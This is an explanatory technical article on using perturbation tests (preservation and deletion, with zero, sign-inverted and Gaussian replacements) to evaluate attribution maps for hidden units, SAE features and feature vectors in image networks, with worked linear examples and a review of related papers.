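# Perturbation tests of attribution maps for a network's internal activations

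## Attribution maps for units inside a network

An attribution map scores each pixel or patch of an input by how much it contributed to some quantity in a neural network. To test a map by perturbation, a researcher keeps the part of the image that the map highlights, changes the rest, runs the network again and measures how far the quantity has moved. Most work on attribution explains a network's final answer, such as an image classifier's score for "rabbit". The tests described here concern quantities that the network computes on the way to that answer. Researchers want maps for these quantities to find out what the inner parts of a network respond to, and a wrong map leads them to mislabel a part.

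### Hidden activations, feature vectors and learned features

Each layer of an image network multiplies the numbers from the layer below by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers between the input and the output are called hidden activations. A unit, or neuron, holds one such number and "fires" when that number is well above zero.

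The activations of a convolutional layer form a grid. At each position, the layer computes the same set of channels, and each channel applies its own small filter to a window of the layer below. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It then updates the tokens layer by layer through self-attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mix of all the others. Many transformers have a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects a summary of the whole image.

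*Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) introduced the term pointwise feature vector (PFV) for all the channel values at one position in a layer. In a transformer, the equivalent is one token's vector. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, that turns an image into 261 tokens of 768 numbers each, so a single layer has 261 PFVs.

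The vector is often more useful to study than a single neuron, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A recognisable concept tends to correspond to a direction in the space of PFVs, spread over many channels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network trained to find such directions. It computes a much longer list of numbers, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b))$, from a hidden vector $h$, then approximately reconstructs $h$ from that list. The training objective penalises the reconstruction error and, in the classic version, also the sum of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry $z_k$ is an SAE feature. Fel and colleagues learned 32,000 features for DINOv2, with about eight active on any one token, and these reproduced more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

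### From a class score to a hidden unit

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define an attribution method as one that takes an input $x$ with parts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and assigns each part a number for its contribution to a target neuron's value $S(x)$. In classification, the target is usually the output neuron of the correct class, but the same methods work for a hidden unit. Five of these methods appear repeatedly in this field.

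- The gradient (or saliency) map scores a pixel by $|\partial S/\partial x_i|$, the rate at which the target changes when the pixel changes slightly.
- Gradient times input multiplies the signed derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$.
- Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline image (often all zeros) to the real one and multiplies it by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so that the scores add up to the difference in $S$ between the two images.
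- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target's activation and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, roughly in proportion to what each lower unit fed into each higher one.
- Occlusion blanks out a pixel or patch and records how much the target drops.

These methods can disagree even on a trivial model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so the first ranks higher. Both rankings are right, because the gradient measures how much another dollar in each investment would add, while the product measures how much of the final capital comes from the money already in each.

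Changing the target from a class score to a hidden unit takes little work. Training sends an error signal backwards from a loss function. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead set the signal to 1 at the unit of interest and 0 at every other unit in its layer, then send that backwards to get the derivative of the unit with respect to each pixel. LRP can start from a hidden unit in the same way, and occlusion only requires measuring the unit's activation instead of the class score. For an SAE feature, the backward pass goes through the SAE's encoder and then down through the layers of the network.

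A PFV is harder to attribute because it consists of many numbers, while the map needs one score per pixel. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, illustrate the problem with two source positions and a target of two channels. Position a contributes (1, −1) and position b contributes (0.4, 0.4). Adding the signed values ranks b higher (0.8 against 0), while adding the absolute values ranks a higher (2 against 0.8). A neuron-by-neuron method gives no basis for choosing between the two sums.

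Their own method for convolutional networks, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), avoids the choice by treating the vector as the unit from the outset. It splits the target vector $v$ into pieces $\hat v_i$, one from each position in the layer below, and gives position $i$ the share $\langle \hat v_i, v\rangle / \lVert v\rVert^2$. A piece's share is large if it points the same way as $v$ and zero if it is at right angles to $v$. The shares sum to one, and repeating the split down to the input yields a map. This is a sensible definition of contribution, but it doesn't guarantee that the high-scoring pixels can produce the vector by themselves.

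### Receptive fields

A unit in a convolutional network can depend only on a limited window of the image, called its receptive field. For example, three 3×3 convolutions in a row give a 7×7 window (*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, 2021). Pixels inside the window can affect the unit by very unequal amounts.

The reason is that pixels near the center have more paths to the unit. Along one axis of that 7-pixel window, the number of paths from each pixel to the unit is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. With more layers the profile approaches a bell curve, which Luo and colleagues prove for simplified networks. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field (ERF). Its width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full window's width grows in proportion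 to that number, so the ERF takes up a shrinking fraction of the window. By their formula, a stack of 20 plain 3×3 layers has a window 41 pixels wide, and roughly 95% of the influence along one axis falls within the middle 15.

The proof assumes equal or random weights and, in its simplest form, no nonlinearity. In experiments on untrained networks, the logarithm of the ERF's size rose with the logarithm of depth at a slope of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Training enlarges the ERF.

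Luo and colleagues mostly report an average ERF over many inputs because, as they explain, a pixel's influence depends on the image once a network contains nonlinear functions. A ReLU that outputs zero blocks every path through it, and different images block different paths. An average ERF therefore describes a unit's typical behavior but doesn't show which pixels mattered in one image. To identify those pixels, Kim and colleagues use the instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF), the region that influences the unit on one input. Formally, the iERF is a set of scores, one per pixel or patch, from an attribution method whose target is that unit's activation. The older notions of a receptive field are of little use in a transformer, since self-attention gives every token access to the whole image from the first layer on.

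An iERF is an attribution map, though the name "receptive field" can suggest a measurement. Any errors in the attribution method therefore carry over to the iERF. Kim and colleagues compute iERFs with SRD in convolutional networks and with AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to attention, in transformers. Another method could produce a different iERF for the same unit on the same photograph.

### Where a unit fires and what made it fire

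Researchers usually label an SAE feature by collecting the images that activate it most, marking the tokens where it is strongest, and looking at the image patches at those positions. This assumes that the evidence for a feature is located where the feature activates, but in a transformer it may be elsewhere in the image. By the later layers, each token has repeatedly absorbed information from the entire image, and the SAE takes that token as input regardless of how much information about the original patch remains.

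The place where a feature fires may not show what it responds to. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, Kim and colleagues found a feature they label "Despair". In their example image, it fires most strongly on a patch of background with no obvious connection to despair, but tracing the activation back to the pixels gives a map that highlights spilled pills. Someone who went by the firing location would have called this a floor detector or found no interpretation. Another of their features fires at seemingly arbitrary spots, but its maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Features on the class token have no location to inspect.

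*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand to see how often a feature fires somewhere other than where its map points. It found few mismatches before layer 9, all on the class token, and mismatches in about 14% of features at layer 22. The count is subjective, as the paper admits. It is also somewhat circular as evidence about causes, because it assumes the map is right wherever the map and the firing location disagree.

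Two other groups reached a similar conclusion without relying on backward attribution. Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that fire all over an image except on the main animal, and that rank among the most important for classes such as rabbit, fox and cat. These features stopped firing when the researchers masked the animal and left the background in place, so they depend on the animal even though they look like background detectors.

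In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two overlapping crops from the same picture, one shifted by a single patch in each direction, and compared the region that both crops share. Patches in that region have the same pixels in both crops; only their position in the frame and the strip of image along the border differ. If a patch's own content decided where a feature fires, the firing pattern should hardly move, and for most features of their CLIP models it hardly did. In CLIP-L/14, though, 4,881 of 32,768 features moved enough to be classed as global in scope, and in two other CLIP models the share was about 30%. The researchers chose each model's cut-off by looking at the distribution of scores, so these proportions are rough. The test shows that the pixels under these features don't fully determine where they fire, but it doesn't identify what else does.

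### Enough to produce the activation, or needed for it

Suppose a map highlights the pills. Saying that the pills drove the unit can mean that they are enough to produce its activation, or that the activation would not have happened without them. A preservation test checks whether the highlighted region is enough by keeping it, perturbing everything else and measuring how much the target activation changes. A good region leaves the activation nearly unchanged. A deletion test checks whether the region is necessary by perturbing it and keeping the rest. Perturbing a good region makes the activation drop sharply.

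A region can be sufficient to activate a unit without being necessary. For example, a unit might fire at full strength whenever it detects a bicycle wheel, whether there is one wheel or two. If the photograph shows a whole bicycle and the map highlights the front wheel, that region is sufficient because the unit still fires fully when only that wheel is kept. It is not necessary, since the back wheel still makes the unit fire fully when the front one is deleted. A researcher who ran only the deletion test would conclude that the map had highlighted the wrong region. The opposite happens when a unit needs two cues together, since each cue is then necessary but not sufficient.

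| What the unit responds to | Keep cue A, perturb the rest | Perturb cue A, keep the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cue A only | activation stays | activation lost |
| Cue A or cue B (both present) | activation stays | activation stays |
| Cue A and cue B together | activation lost | activation lost |

Ancona and colleagues examine when the scores of a group of pixels add up to the change caused by removing the whole group. No scoring rule can meet this condition both for each wheel alone and for the two wheels together. Removing either wheel alone changes nothing, so each should score 0, but removing both takes away the entire activation, so their scores should add up to all of it. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare meet the condition for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

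The paper also shows what may be the same effect in a real network, a small classifier of handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and single-pixel occlusion did not. When the researchers removed pixels in order of score, the output changed faster at first with occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels it changed more with that of Integrated Gradients. The researchers suggest that each pixel in the middle matters little by itself and that the larger change comes from removing several together.

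The "despair" feature may belong in the last row of the table. In their 2025 paper, Han and colleagues report that it fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. If so, the pills are necessary but not sufficient, and a mask that kept only the pills would fail a preservation test even though the map had identified a real cause. Han and colleagues based this finding on looking at example images, so it is a hypothesis for such tests to check. The group has also become more careful about the word "cause". They called their method Causal Feature Explanation in the 2025 paper. In the 2026 paper, they kept the acronym but renamed the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, and they disclaimed formal causal identification. There they describe their main quantitative check, which restores patches to a blank image one by one, as a proxy for sufficiency.

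## Keeping the highlighted region and perturbing the rest

A preservation test requires a trained network, an image, a target activation and an attribution map for that activation. The network's weights stay fixed, so any change in the target activation comes from the replaced pixels.

### The procedure

For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a budget of 10% lets a mask keep about 5,000 of the 50,176 pixels.

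1. Run the network on the original image $x$ and record the target activation $a$. This is a single number for a neuron or an SAE feature, and a list of numbers for a PFV.
2. Compute the attribution map for that target.
3. Sort the pixels by score and keep the top 10%. The mask $M$ has a 1 at each kept pixel and a 0 everywhere else.
4. Build the perturbed image $x' = M * x + (1 - M) * r$, where $*$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $r$ is an image of replacement values, such as zeros or noise.
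5. Run the network on $x'$ and record the same target again, now called $a'$.
6. Measure the distance between $a$ and $a'$. Repeat over many images and targets, and do the same with masks that keep a random 10% of the pixels.

Exchanging $M$ and $1 - M$ in the formula gives the deletion test.

In a convolutional network, a unit with a receptive field 41 pixels wide can depend on only 1,681 pixels, about 3% of the photograph. A mask with a budget of 10% of the photograph could keep all of them, and the activation would not change, however badly the map had ranked them. The researcher should therefore count the budget as a share of the receptive field and draw the random masks from within it. This adjustment is unnecessary in a transformer, where the receptive field is the whole image.

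Some masks are soft, with values between 0 and 1, so that a pixel with $M = 0.5$ is an even blend of photograph and replacement. A soft mask can meet a limit on its total without picking out any region, because a value of 0.1 at every pixel gives the same total as keeping a tenth of the pixels. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, raise this objection to methods that penalise only the total. They train a network to produce masks, using a penalty that pulls the distribution of mask values towards a target distribution concentrated near 0 and 1. The target has a mean of 0.29, so a mask that matched it exactly would keep a little under a third of the image.

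A hard mask has the drawback of creating new edges where the kept region meets the replacement. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a related test that avoids these edges. The test moves a soft round spot across the image in two-pixel steps, blends the pixels under the spot into their average brightness, and measures how much an image encoder's features change. This amounts to a small deletion test at each location. The strength of the blend falls off from the center as a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, but the replacement contains no noise.

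The researcher also has to decide where in the layer to read $a'$. The original position is the strictest choice. Taking the largest value over all positions is looser, since a feature that vanished from one token and appeared on another would still count as preserved. That may be reasonable for transformer features, which often fire in places with no clear link to their evidence, but it tests whether the highlighted region is enough to activate the feature anywhere in the layer, rather than at the original position.

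### Measuring the change

Two distances are in common use for vectors, the relative Euclidean distance and the cosine distance:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\lVert a' - a\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}, \qquad d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{\langle a, a'\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a'\rVert}.$$

Both equal zero when nothing has changed. They come apart once something has:

| Perturbed vector $a'$ | Relative Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
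|---|---|---|
| Same direction, half the length | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same length, turned by 29° | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| All zeros | 1 | undefined |
| Same length, reversed | 2 | 2 |

The relative Euclidean distance doesn't distinguish between a vector that has become shorter and one that has changed direction. Since directions tend to correspond to concepts, a shorter vector may represent the same concept less strongly, while one that has changed direction may partly represent a different concept. The distance also becomes unstable when the original vector is short, and a few channels with large values can dominate it.

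Cosine distance ignores length. If a perturbation shrank a PFV to a hundredth of its length without changing its direction, the cosine distance would be zero, although the layers above would receive almost nothing. Cosine distance is also useless for a single neuron or an SAE feature, because any two positive numbers have a cosine distance of zero. For these targets, the ratio $a'/a$ is the simplest measure, and it shows whether the activation rose or fell.

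If $\rho$ is the length of $a'$ divided by that of $a$, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

$$d_{\text{rel}}^2 = 1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho\cos\theta.$$

Reporting $\rho$ and $\cos\theta$ separately therefore gives a reader everything that is in both distances, and costs nothing extra to compute.

Replacing a vector with zeros gives a relative distance of 1, which is a useful baseline for judging published results. Kim and colleagues use the same measure for another purpose, to check how well different methods reconstruct the PFVs of ResNet50, a standard convolutional classifier, as sums of concept directions. In one early block, the relative error was 0.37 for a clustering method and 1.90 for an SAE, so by this measure the SAE's reconstruction was worse than replacing every vector with zeros.

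Formby and colleagues use a third option, mean squared difference. It doesn't divide by the length of the original vector, so its size depends on the scale of the layer and isn't comparable across layers or networks.

### How SRD builds a map for a hidden vector

SRD takes a whole PFV as its target, so its maps are natural candidates for a preservation test. In a convolutional layer, it splits the target vector $v_j$, taken before the ReLU, as follows:

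$$v_j = \sum_i \hat v_{i\to j}, \qquad \hat v_{i\to j} = W_{i\to j}\,v_i + b\,\frac{\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert v_k\rVert}.$$

The first term of each piece is exact, because convolution multiplies each lower vector by its own weight matrix and adds the results. The bias $b$ is a constant that comes from no position. Han and colleagues, who introduced SRD in 2024, divide it among the positions in proportion to the lengths of their vectors, which is a convention. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each channel, so a position's piece then contains only the channels in which that position had the largest value.

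Each piece then receives its share, $\mu_{i\to j}$, by the formula given earlier. A share can be negative, when a piece points against the target, and the others then add up to more than one. Finally, the target's map is the weighted sum of the maps of the positions below it:

$$\text{ERF}_j = \sum_i \mu_{i\to j}\,\text{ERF}_i.$$

The recursion ends at the pixels, where each pixel's map is the pixel itself. Suppose a target takes a share of 0.7 from position A and 0.3 from position B. A's map gives 0.6 to the first pixel and 0.4 to the second, while B's gives 0.5 each to the second and the third. The target's map then gives 0.42 to the first pixel, 0.43 to the second and 0.15 to the third. The second pixel has the largest share because both positions draw on it, even though A contributes more than B and relies more on the first pixel.

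A piece with a high share can still fail to reproduce the target alone. Let the target be $(1, 0)$, made of the pieces $(1, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. SRD gives the first piece a share of 1 and the second a share of 0, because the second is at right angles to the target. But keeping only the first piece gives $(1, 1)$, whose relative distance from the target is 1, the same as that of an all-zero vector. The second piece is needed to cancel the first piece's value in the second channel, even though its share is 0. A preservation test would catch this problem, which is a good reason to run one on SRD maps.

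Gradients have a different weakness in this test. The derivative that Luo and colleagues use is taken at the original image and describes the effect of very small changes, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing most of the image at once, as a preservation test does. SRD traces a hidden vector without gradients, but its shares also describe only the network's computation on the original image, which differs from its computation on the perturbed one.

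Han and colleagues offer only visual evidence for their hidden-layer maps. They take a PFV, find the most similar PFVs from other images, and draw the ERF of each. In their example, the neighbors all show something like a fluffy bird's head, and the vectors feeding into the target show a bird's head, a beak and a small animal's head. The pictures suggest that the maps highlight related content, but they can't show whether the highlighted pixels are enough to produce the vector. The paper's numerical comparisons all concern class scores.

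### Three replacements in one protocol

The formula for $x'$ leaves the replacement $r$ open, and the result can depend heavily on it. A careful protocol therefore keeps the masks the same and runs the test with three perturbation types:

- Zero: $r = 0$. Many networks subtract the average color of the training images from each pixel first, in which case zero means that average color.
- Sign-inverted: $r = -x$, which makes $x' = (2M - 1) * x$. Kept pixels retain their values and all others flip sign.
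- Gaussian: each value of $r$ is a random draw from a bell curve. The researcher repeats the run with several draws and averages the activation change.

Sign inversion with a soft mask sets a pixel with $M = 0.5$ to zero, so the inversion test becomes a zeroing test at middle mask values. Hard masks avoid this because they have no middle values.

For each perturbation type, the result is easier to interpret alongside the activation change under random masks and the change when the mask keeps nothing. The latter measures the effect of perturbing the whole image. If inverting the whole image moves a vector by 1.6 and zeroing it moves the vector by 0.8, then a change of 0.4 is a quarter of the full change for inversion and half of it for zeroing. If a map beats random masks under all three replacements, its success is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

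### The nearest published experiments

Three papers from the group behind SRD include experiments that share parts of this design, but none runs the full comparison on a hidden unit.

An experiment by Han and colleagues on what they call activation-pattern-only prediction is the closest in its choice of replacements. They ran a classifier on a photograph and recorded whether each unit was on or off. Then they replaced the entire photograph with zeros, ones or Gaussian noise and ran the network again, forcing every unit to keep its recorded state. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images that each of three of the eight networks still classified correctly.

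| Network | Photograph | Zeros | Ones | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.8 | 57.5 | 52.7 | 29.0 |
| ResNet50 | 74.5 | 56.9 | 52.0 | 30.4 |
| ResNet152 | 77.0 | 61.2 | 55.9 | 35.6 |

With zeros as the replacement, the network named the right class more than half the time, whereas guessing would give 0.1%. No pixel of the photograph remained, but the pattern of active and inactive units carried enough information to identify the class. In a variant that also set negative values to zero, accuracy came within about three points of the original for every network and every replacement.

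The mask in this experiment kept nothing and the target was a class, so it was not a preservation test, but it bears on how to run one. The order of the three replacements was the same in all three networks, and the gap between zeros and Gaussian noise was more than 25 percentage points, so testing only one replacement would have given an incomplete result. The experiment also shows why the second run must compute its own on and off states. Carrying them over from the original image would pass information about the whole photograph to the target, including the parts the mask was supposed to remove.

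Han and colleagues also report a fidelity score. They set 200 random pixels of an image to zero, repeat this many times, and measure the correlation between the drop in the class score and the sum of those pixels' attribution scores. On 752 images, a version of SRD with 28 × 28 maps had the highest fidelity of all the methods compared, 0.206 on VGG16 and 0.142 on ResNet50. Their full-resolution version, which is closer to the pixel-level maps of hidden vectors, reached only 0.069 and 0.082. On VGG16, the plain gradient map scored higher, at 0.093.

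All of these correlations are low. The test also removes only 0.4% of the pixels at a time, whereas a preservation test with a 10% budget replaces 90% of them. Success on one test is therefore only weak evidence of success on the other. The same paper also adds Gaussian noise to images in a stability test, but it measures how much the attribution map changes, without measuring the activation.

In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) measure a hidden target and include a random baseline, but they perturb concepts instead of pixels. They rewrite the activations of one ResNet50 block as a weighted sum of concept vectors, which are directions found by clustering PFVs. The attribution method, Generalized Integrated Gradients, ranks these concepts by their contribution to one target concept in a later block. They remove or insert the concepts in that order and pass the result through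 the intervening layers. In the later block, they find the PFV with the largest component along the target direction and divide that component by its original value. They track only one PFV because a concept such as "dog nose" may occupy less than a tenth of the image.

Across the five pairs of blocks tested, the target fell faster under deletion and rose faster under insertion when concepts followed the Generalized Integrated Gradients ranking than when they came in random order. The sample is small, since the averages cover 20 images and the five most important target concepts. The test also favors the method. Generalized Integrated Gradients scores a concept by scaling all the source activations up from zero and tracking the target's component, and the test tracks much the same quantity as it removes concepts. Beating a random order shows that the ranking contains information, but it is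 weaker evidence of how the ranking would fare under a different kind of perturbation.

In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues repeated this experiment on 100 images. They replaced the component along the target direction with cosine similarity, arguing that differences in activation scale distort that component. The change matters for the reasons given in the table of distances. For example, a target that kept its direction but lost nine-tenths of its strength would have counted as a near-total loss under the 2024 measure and as no loss under the 2026 one.

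### How well any mask could do

A map can fail a preservation test because it ranks the pixels badly, or because no region of the permitted size could reproduce the activation. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how well the best mask of that size would have done. Trying every mask is infeasible, since there are about $10^{27}$ ways to keep 20 patches of a photograph divided into 196.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for a good mask by optimisation. They fix the area that the mask may keep, require the mask to be smooth, and adjust it step by step to make a chosen output $S$ as large as possible:

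$$M^{*} = \arg\max_{M:\ \text{area}(M) = b} S\big(M * x + (1 - M) * r\big).$$

The result is an extremal perturbation. If $S$ is the activation of a hidden neuron, $M^{*}$ marks the region of area $b$ that most excites that neuron. This search optimises the test's outcome directly, whereas an attribution method computes scores whose quality is tested afterwards.

The optimised mask serves as an upper reference and the random baseline as a lower one. Suppose random masks give an activation change of 0.8, an attribution map gives 0.5 and an optimised mask gives 0.2. The map is then halfway between the random baseline and the best known result. If the optimised mask had given 0.45, the same map would be close to the best known result at that budget, and the researcher should conclude that the evidence for this unit covers a larger area than the budget allows.

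To find a region that preserves a unit's activation, the search has to minimise the change in activation instead of maximising the activation. The two goals differ whenever part of the image suppresses the unit. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, inserting only the concepts with positive scores sometimes pushed the target above its original value, and inserting the negative ones afterwards brought it back down. A mask that maximises a neuron's activation would also leave out whatever suppresses it, and so would score badly on preservation.

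An optimised mask is only an estimate of the limit. The search may stop at a local optimum, and the smoothness requirement excludes scattered pixels that might do better. The search may also err in the other direction by finding an outline whose shape excites the unit but has little to do with what drove the unit in the original photograph. Requiring smoothness makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

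The search also has to start afresh for every image, and Formby and colleagues criticize such methods for the computation this takes. They instead train a second network to produce the mask in a single pass. They replace the masked-out pixels with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the image. They prefer this to blanking the pixels out because it keeps the image closer to the data the classifier was trained on. Their training objective includes a form of the preservation test, the mean squared difference between the embeddings of the masked and unmasked images. An embedding here is the vector that the classifier's last step takes as input.

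But Formby and colleagues train the classifier, a ResNet-18, at the same time. The embeddings of the masked and original images can therefore be close because the mask is well chosen or because the classifier has learned to give masked images the embedding of the originals. They describe the resulting masks as causal explanations of what is sufficient for a prediction. That fairly describes what the objective encourages for the classifier they trained, but it doesn't show whether a map is right for a network that someone else has already trained on ordinary photographs.

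### What a small change means

If the activation changes little, and clearly less than it does with random masks, the kept region was enough to produce roughly the original activation with that particular replacement around it. This result is solid for that one image and unit, and it is often what a researcher wants when labelling a hidden feature.

Without the comparison, a small change can be misleading. A layer's PFVs may share a large constant component, so even unrelated photographs give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. If two such vectors typically have a cosine distance of 0.1, a change of 0.08 after perturbation is almost as large as the change from swapping in a different photograph. Subtracting the layer's average vector from both $a$ and $a'$ before computing the cosine removes most of this effect.

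A small change also doesn't show that the map's finer details are correct. The mask depends only on which pixels fall within the budget, so two maps that rank the same 5,000 pixels in opposite orders get identical results. The region may also be larger than necessary. Unless the researcher repeats the test with smaller budgets, a map that spreads its top scores over a dog and the grass around it can pass as easily as one that highlights only the dog. A part of the image outside the mask might also have been enough, as with the two bicycle wheels.

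Equal activations also don't imply equal computations, because a neuron's activation is a single number that the network can compute in different ways. Once the background is removed, a unit that had responded to a dog's face in its surroundings might respond just as strongly to the sharp outline that the mask creates around the face. Such a coincidence is less likely for a whole PFV, because hundreds of channels would have to match at once.

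Large changes are harder to interpret than small ones. The map may have missed the evidence, or the evidence may lie in a combination of regions too big for the budget. The map may also have been right, and the replacement itself may have caused the change. If fine-grained texture inhibits a unit, then surrounding the correct region with Gaussian noise will silence the unit, and the test will penalize the map even though it found the right pixels.

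## What zero, sign-inverted and Gaussian noise each measure

For a linear unit, we can calculate how much of a change in activation comes from the contributions of the perturbed pixels and how much comes from the values that replace them. Real hidden units are not linear, but the linear case shows which kind of attribution map does well under each type of perturbation, and why.

### A linear unit

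A linear unit computes $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Pixel $i$ therefore contributes $w_i x_i$ to the activation. Let $P$ be the set of perturbed pixels and $r_i$ the new value of pixel $i$. The kept pixels and the constant are the same in both runs, so they cancel:

$$z' - z = \sum_{i \in P} w_i\,(r_i - x_i).$$

All the sums below run over the perturbed pixels.

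- Zero: with $r_i = 0$, the change is $-\sum w_i x_i$ and its square is $(\sum w_i x_i)^2$.
- Sign inversion: with $r_i = -x_i$, the change is $-2\sum w_i x_i$ and its square is $4(\sum w_i x_i)^2$.
- Gaussian replacement: $r_i = \varepsilon_i$, an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The change is $\sum w_i \varepsilon_i - \sum w_i x_i$. Squaring it produces a cross term that averages to zero, and $(\sum w_i \varepsilon_i)^2$ averages to $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2$ because the draws are independent. The average squared change is $(\sum w_i x_i)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum w_i^2$.
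- Added Gaussian noise: with $r_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$, the pixel values cancel and the average squared change is $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2$.

Sign inversion gives four times the result of zeroing for every mask, so it ranks masks in the same order and adds no information. The same holds for a PFV whose channels are all linear, because the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their channels.

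Added Gaussian noise does not depend on the pixel values, so the change in a linear unit's output is smallest when the mask keeps the pixels with the largest squared weights. Those weights are the unit's derivatives, so the plain gradient map always gives the best possible mask. This happens because the map and the test both measure how sensitive the unit is to each pixel.

The zero and sign-inversion tests depend on the products $w_i x_i$, which are the scores that gradient times input assigns. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, one version of LRP and single-pixel occlusion all give these same scores. Both tests therefore favour all four methods, but the methods are not guaranteed to score best. If every contribution is positive, keeping the largest ones gives the smallest change, but contributions of opposite sign can cancel.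 Suppose four pixels contribute 5, −5, 1 and 1, and the mask may keep two. Keeping the 5 and the −5 and zeroing the rest changes the output by 2, while keeping the two 1s leaves it unchanged because the removed 5 and −5 cancel.

Gaussian replacement combines contribution and sensitivity, and $\sigma$ sets their relative weight. If the noise has mean $\mu$ instead of 0, $x_i - \mu$ replaces $x_i$ in the formula.

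### Four pixels and two masks

Take a unit with weights $w = (2, 1, -1, 3)$ and $b = 0$, and an input $x = (1, 2, 1, 0)$. The four contributions are 2, 2, −1 and 0, so the activation is 3. Mask A keeps pixels 1 and 2, which have the highest scores under gradient times input. Mask B keeps pixels 1 and 4, which have the largest gradients. With $\sigma = 1$, the squared changes are:

| Perturbation type | Average squared change | Mask A | Mask B |
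|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $(\sum w_i x_i)^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Sign inversion | $4(\sum w_i x_i)^2$ | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian replacement | $(\sum w_i x_i)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum w_i^2$ | 11 | 3 |
| Added Gaussian noise | $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2$ | 10 | 2 |

Setting the perturbed pixels to zero gives both masks the same squared change in activation, although the activation moves in opposite directions. Mask A raises it from 3 to 4, because zeroing pixel 3 removes a negative contribution. Mask B lowers it from 3 to 2, because the perturbed pixels had contributed 2 and −1, a total of 1. The ratio $a'/a$ shows this difference in direction.

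Pixel 4 accounts for most of the gap under noise. Its value is 0, so zeroing it or flipping its sign does nothing. Its weight is 3, so noise on it adds 9 to the squared change, and mask A leaves it exposed to that noise. Under added noise, mask A does even worse than keeping two pixels at random, which would average 7.5. Both results are correct, because pixel 4 contributed nothing to this activation but the unit is more sensitive to it than to any other pixel.

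How much this matters depends on the size of the noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, Gaussian replacement gives 1.10 for mask A and 1.02 for mask B, so the masks almost tie again. A result for "Gaussian noise" is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\sigma$.

A single draw is also unreliable. For mask A under Gaussian replacement, the squared change has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of about 15, so averaging 100 draws still leaves a standard error of about 1.5. Averaging the activations instead of the distances would cancel the noise and make Gaussian replacement equivalent to the zero test.

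### What nonlinear layers change

Suppose the same unit passes its sum through a ReLU, and a mask keeps pixels 3 and 4. The perturbed pixels contributed 4, so zeroing them lowers the sum from 3 to −1, and inverting their signs lowers it to −5. The ReLU turns both sums into 0, so the squared change is 9 in both cases, instead of 16 and 64 without the ReLU.

The two tests can then also rank masks differently. Suppose the perturbed pixels contributed 2 for one mask and −1.8 for another. Setting them to zero changes the activation by 2 for the first mask and by 1.8 for the second, so the second mask is better. Inverting them pushes the sum below zero for the first mask, where the ReLU limits the activation's fall to 3, and raises the activation by 3.6 for the second. The first mask is then better.

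Added Gaussian noise moves a linear unit's activation up as often as down, but a ReLU cuts off the downward moves below zero, so the noise also raises the average activation. If the sum is 0 before the noise and the perturbed pixels have $\sum w_i^2 = 10$, noise with $\sigma = 1$ raises the average activation from 0 to about 1.3. In deeper layers, several such effects combine, and a perturbed image may reach the same activation through a different set of intermediate units.

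Real networks vary a lot in how far they depart from the linear case. Ancona and colleagues measured this with the kind of correlation that Han and colleagues later used for their fidelity score, but zeroed random groups of many different sizes. For single-pixel occlusion, the correlation fell steadily as the groups grew in every network they tested. In a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every group size. The zero formula therefore describes that network fairly well, but it describes deep image classifiers less well when a mask removes most of the picture.

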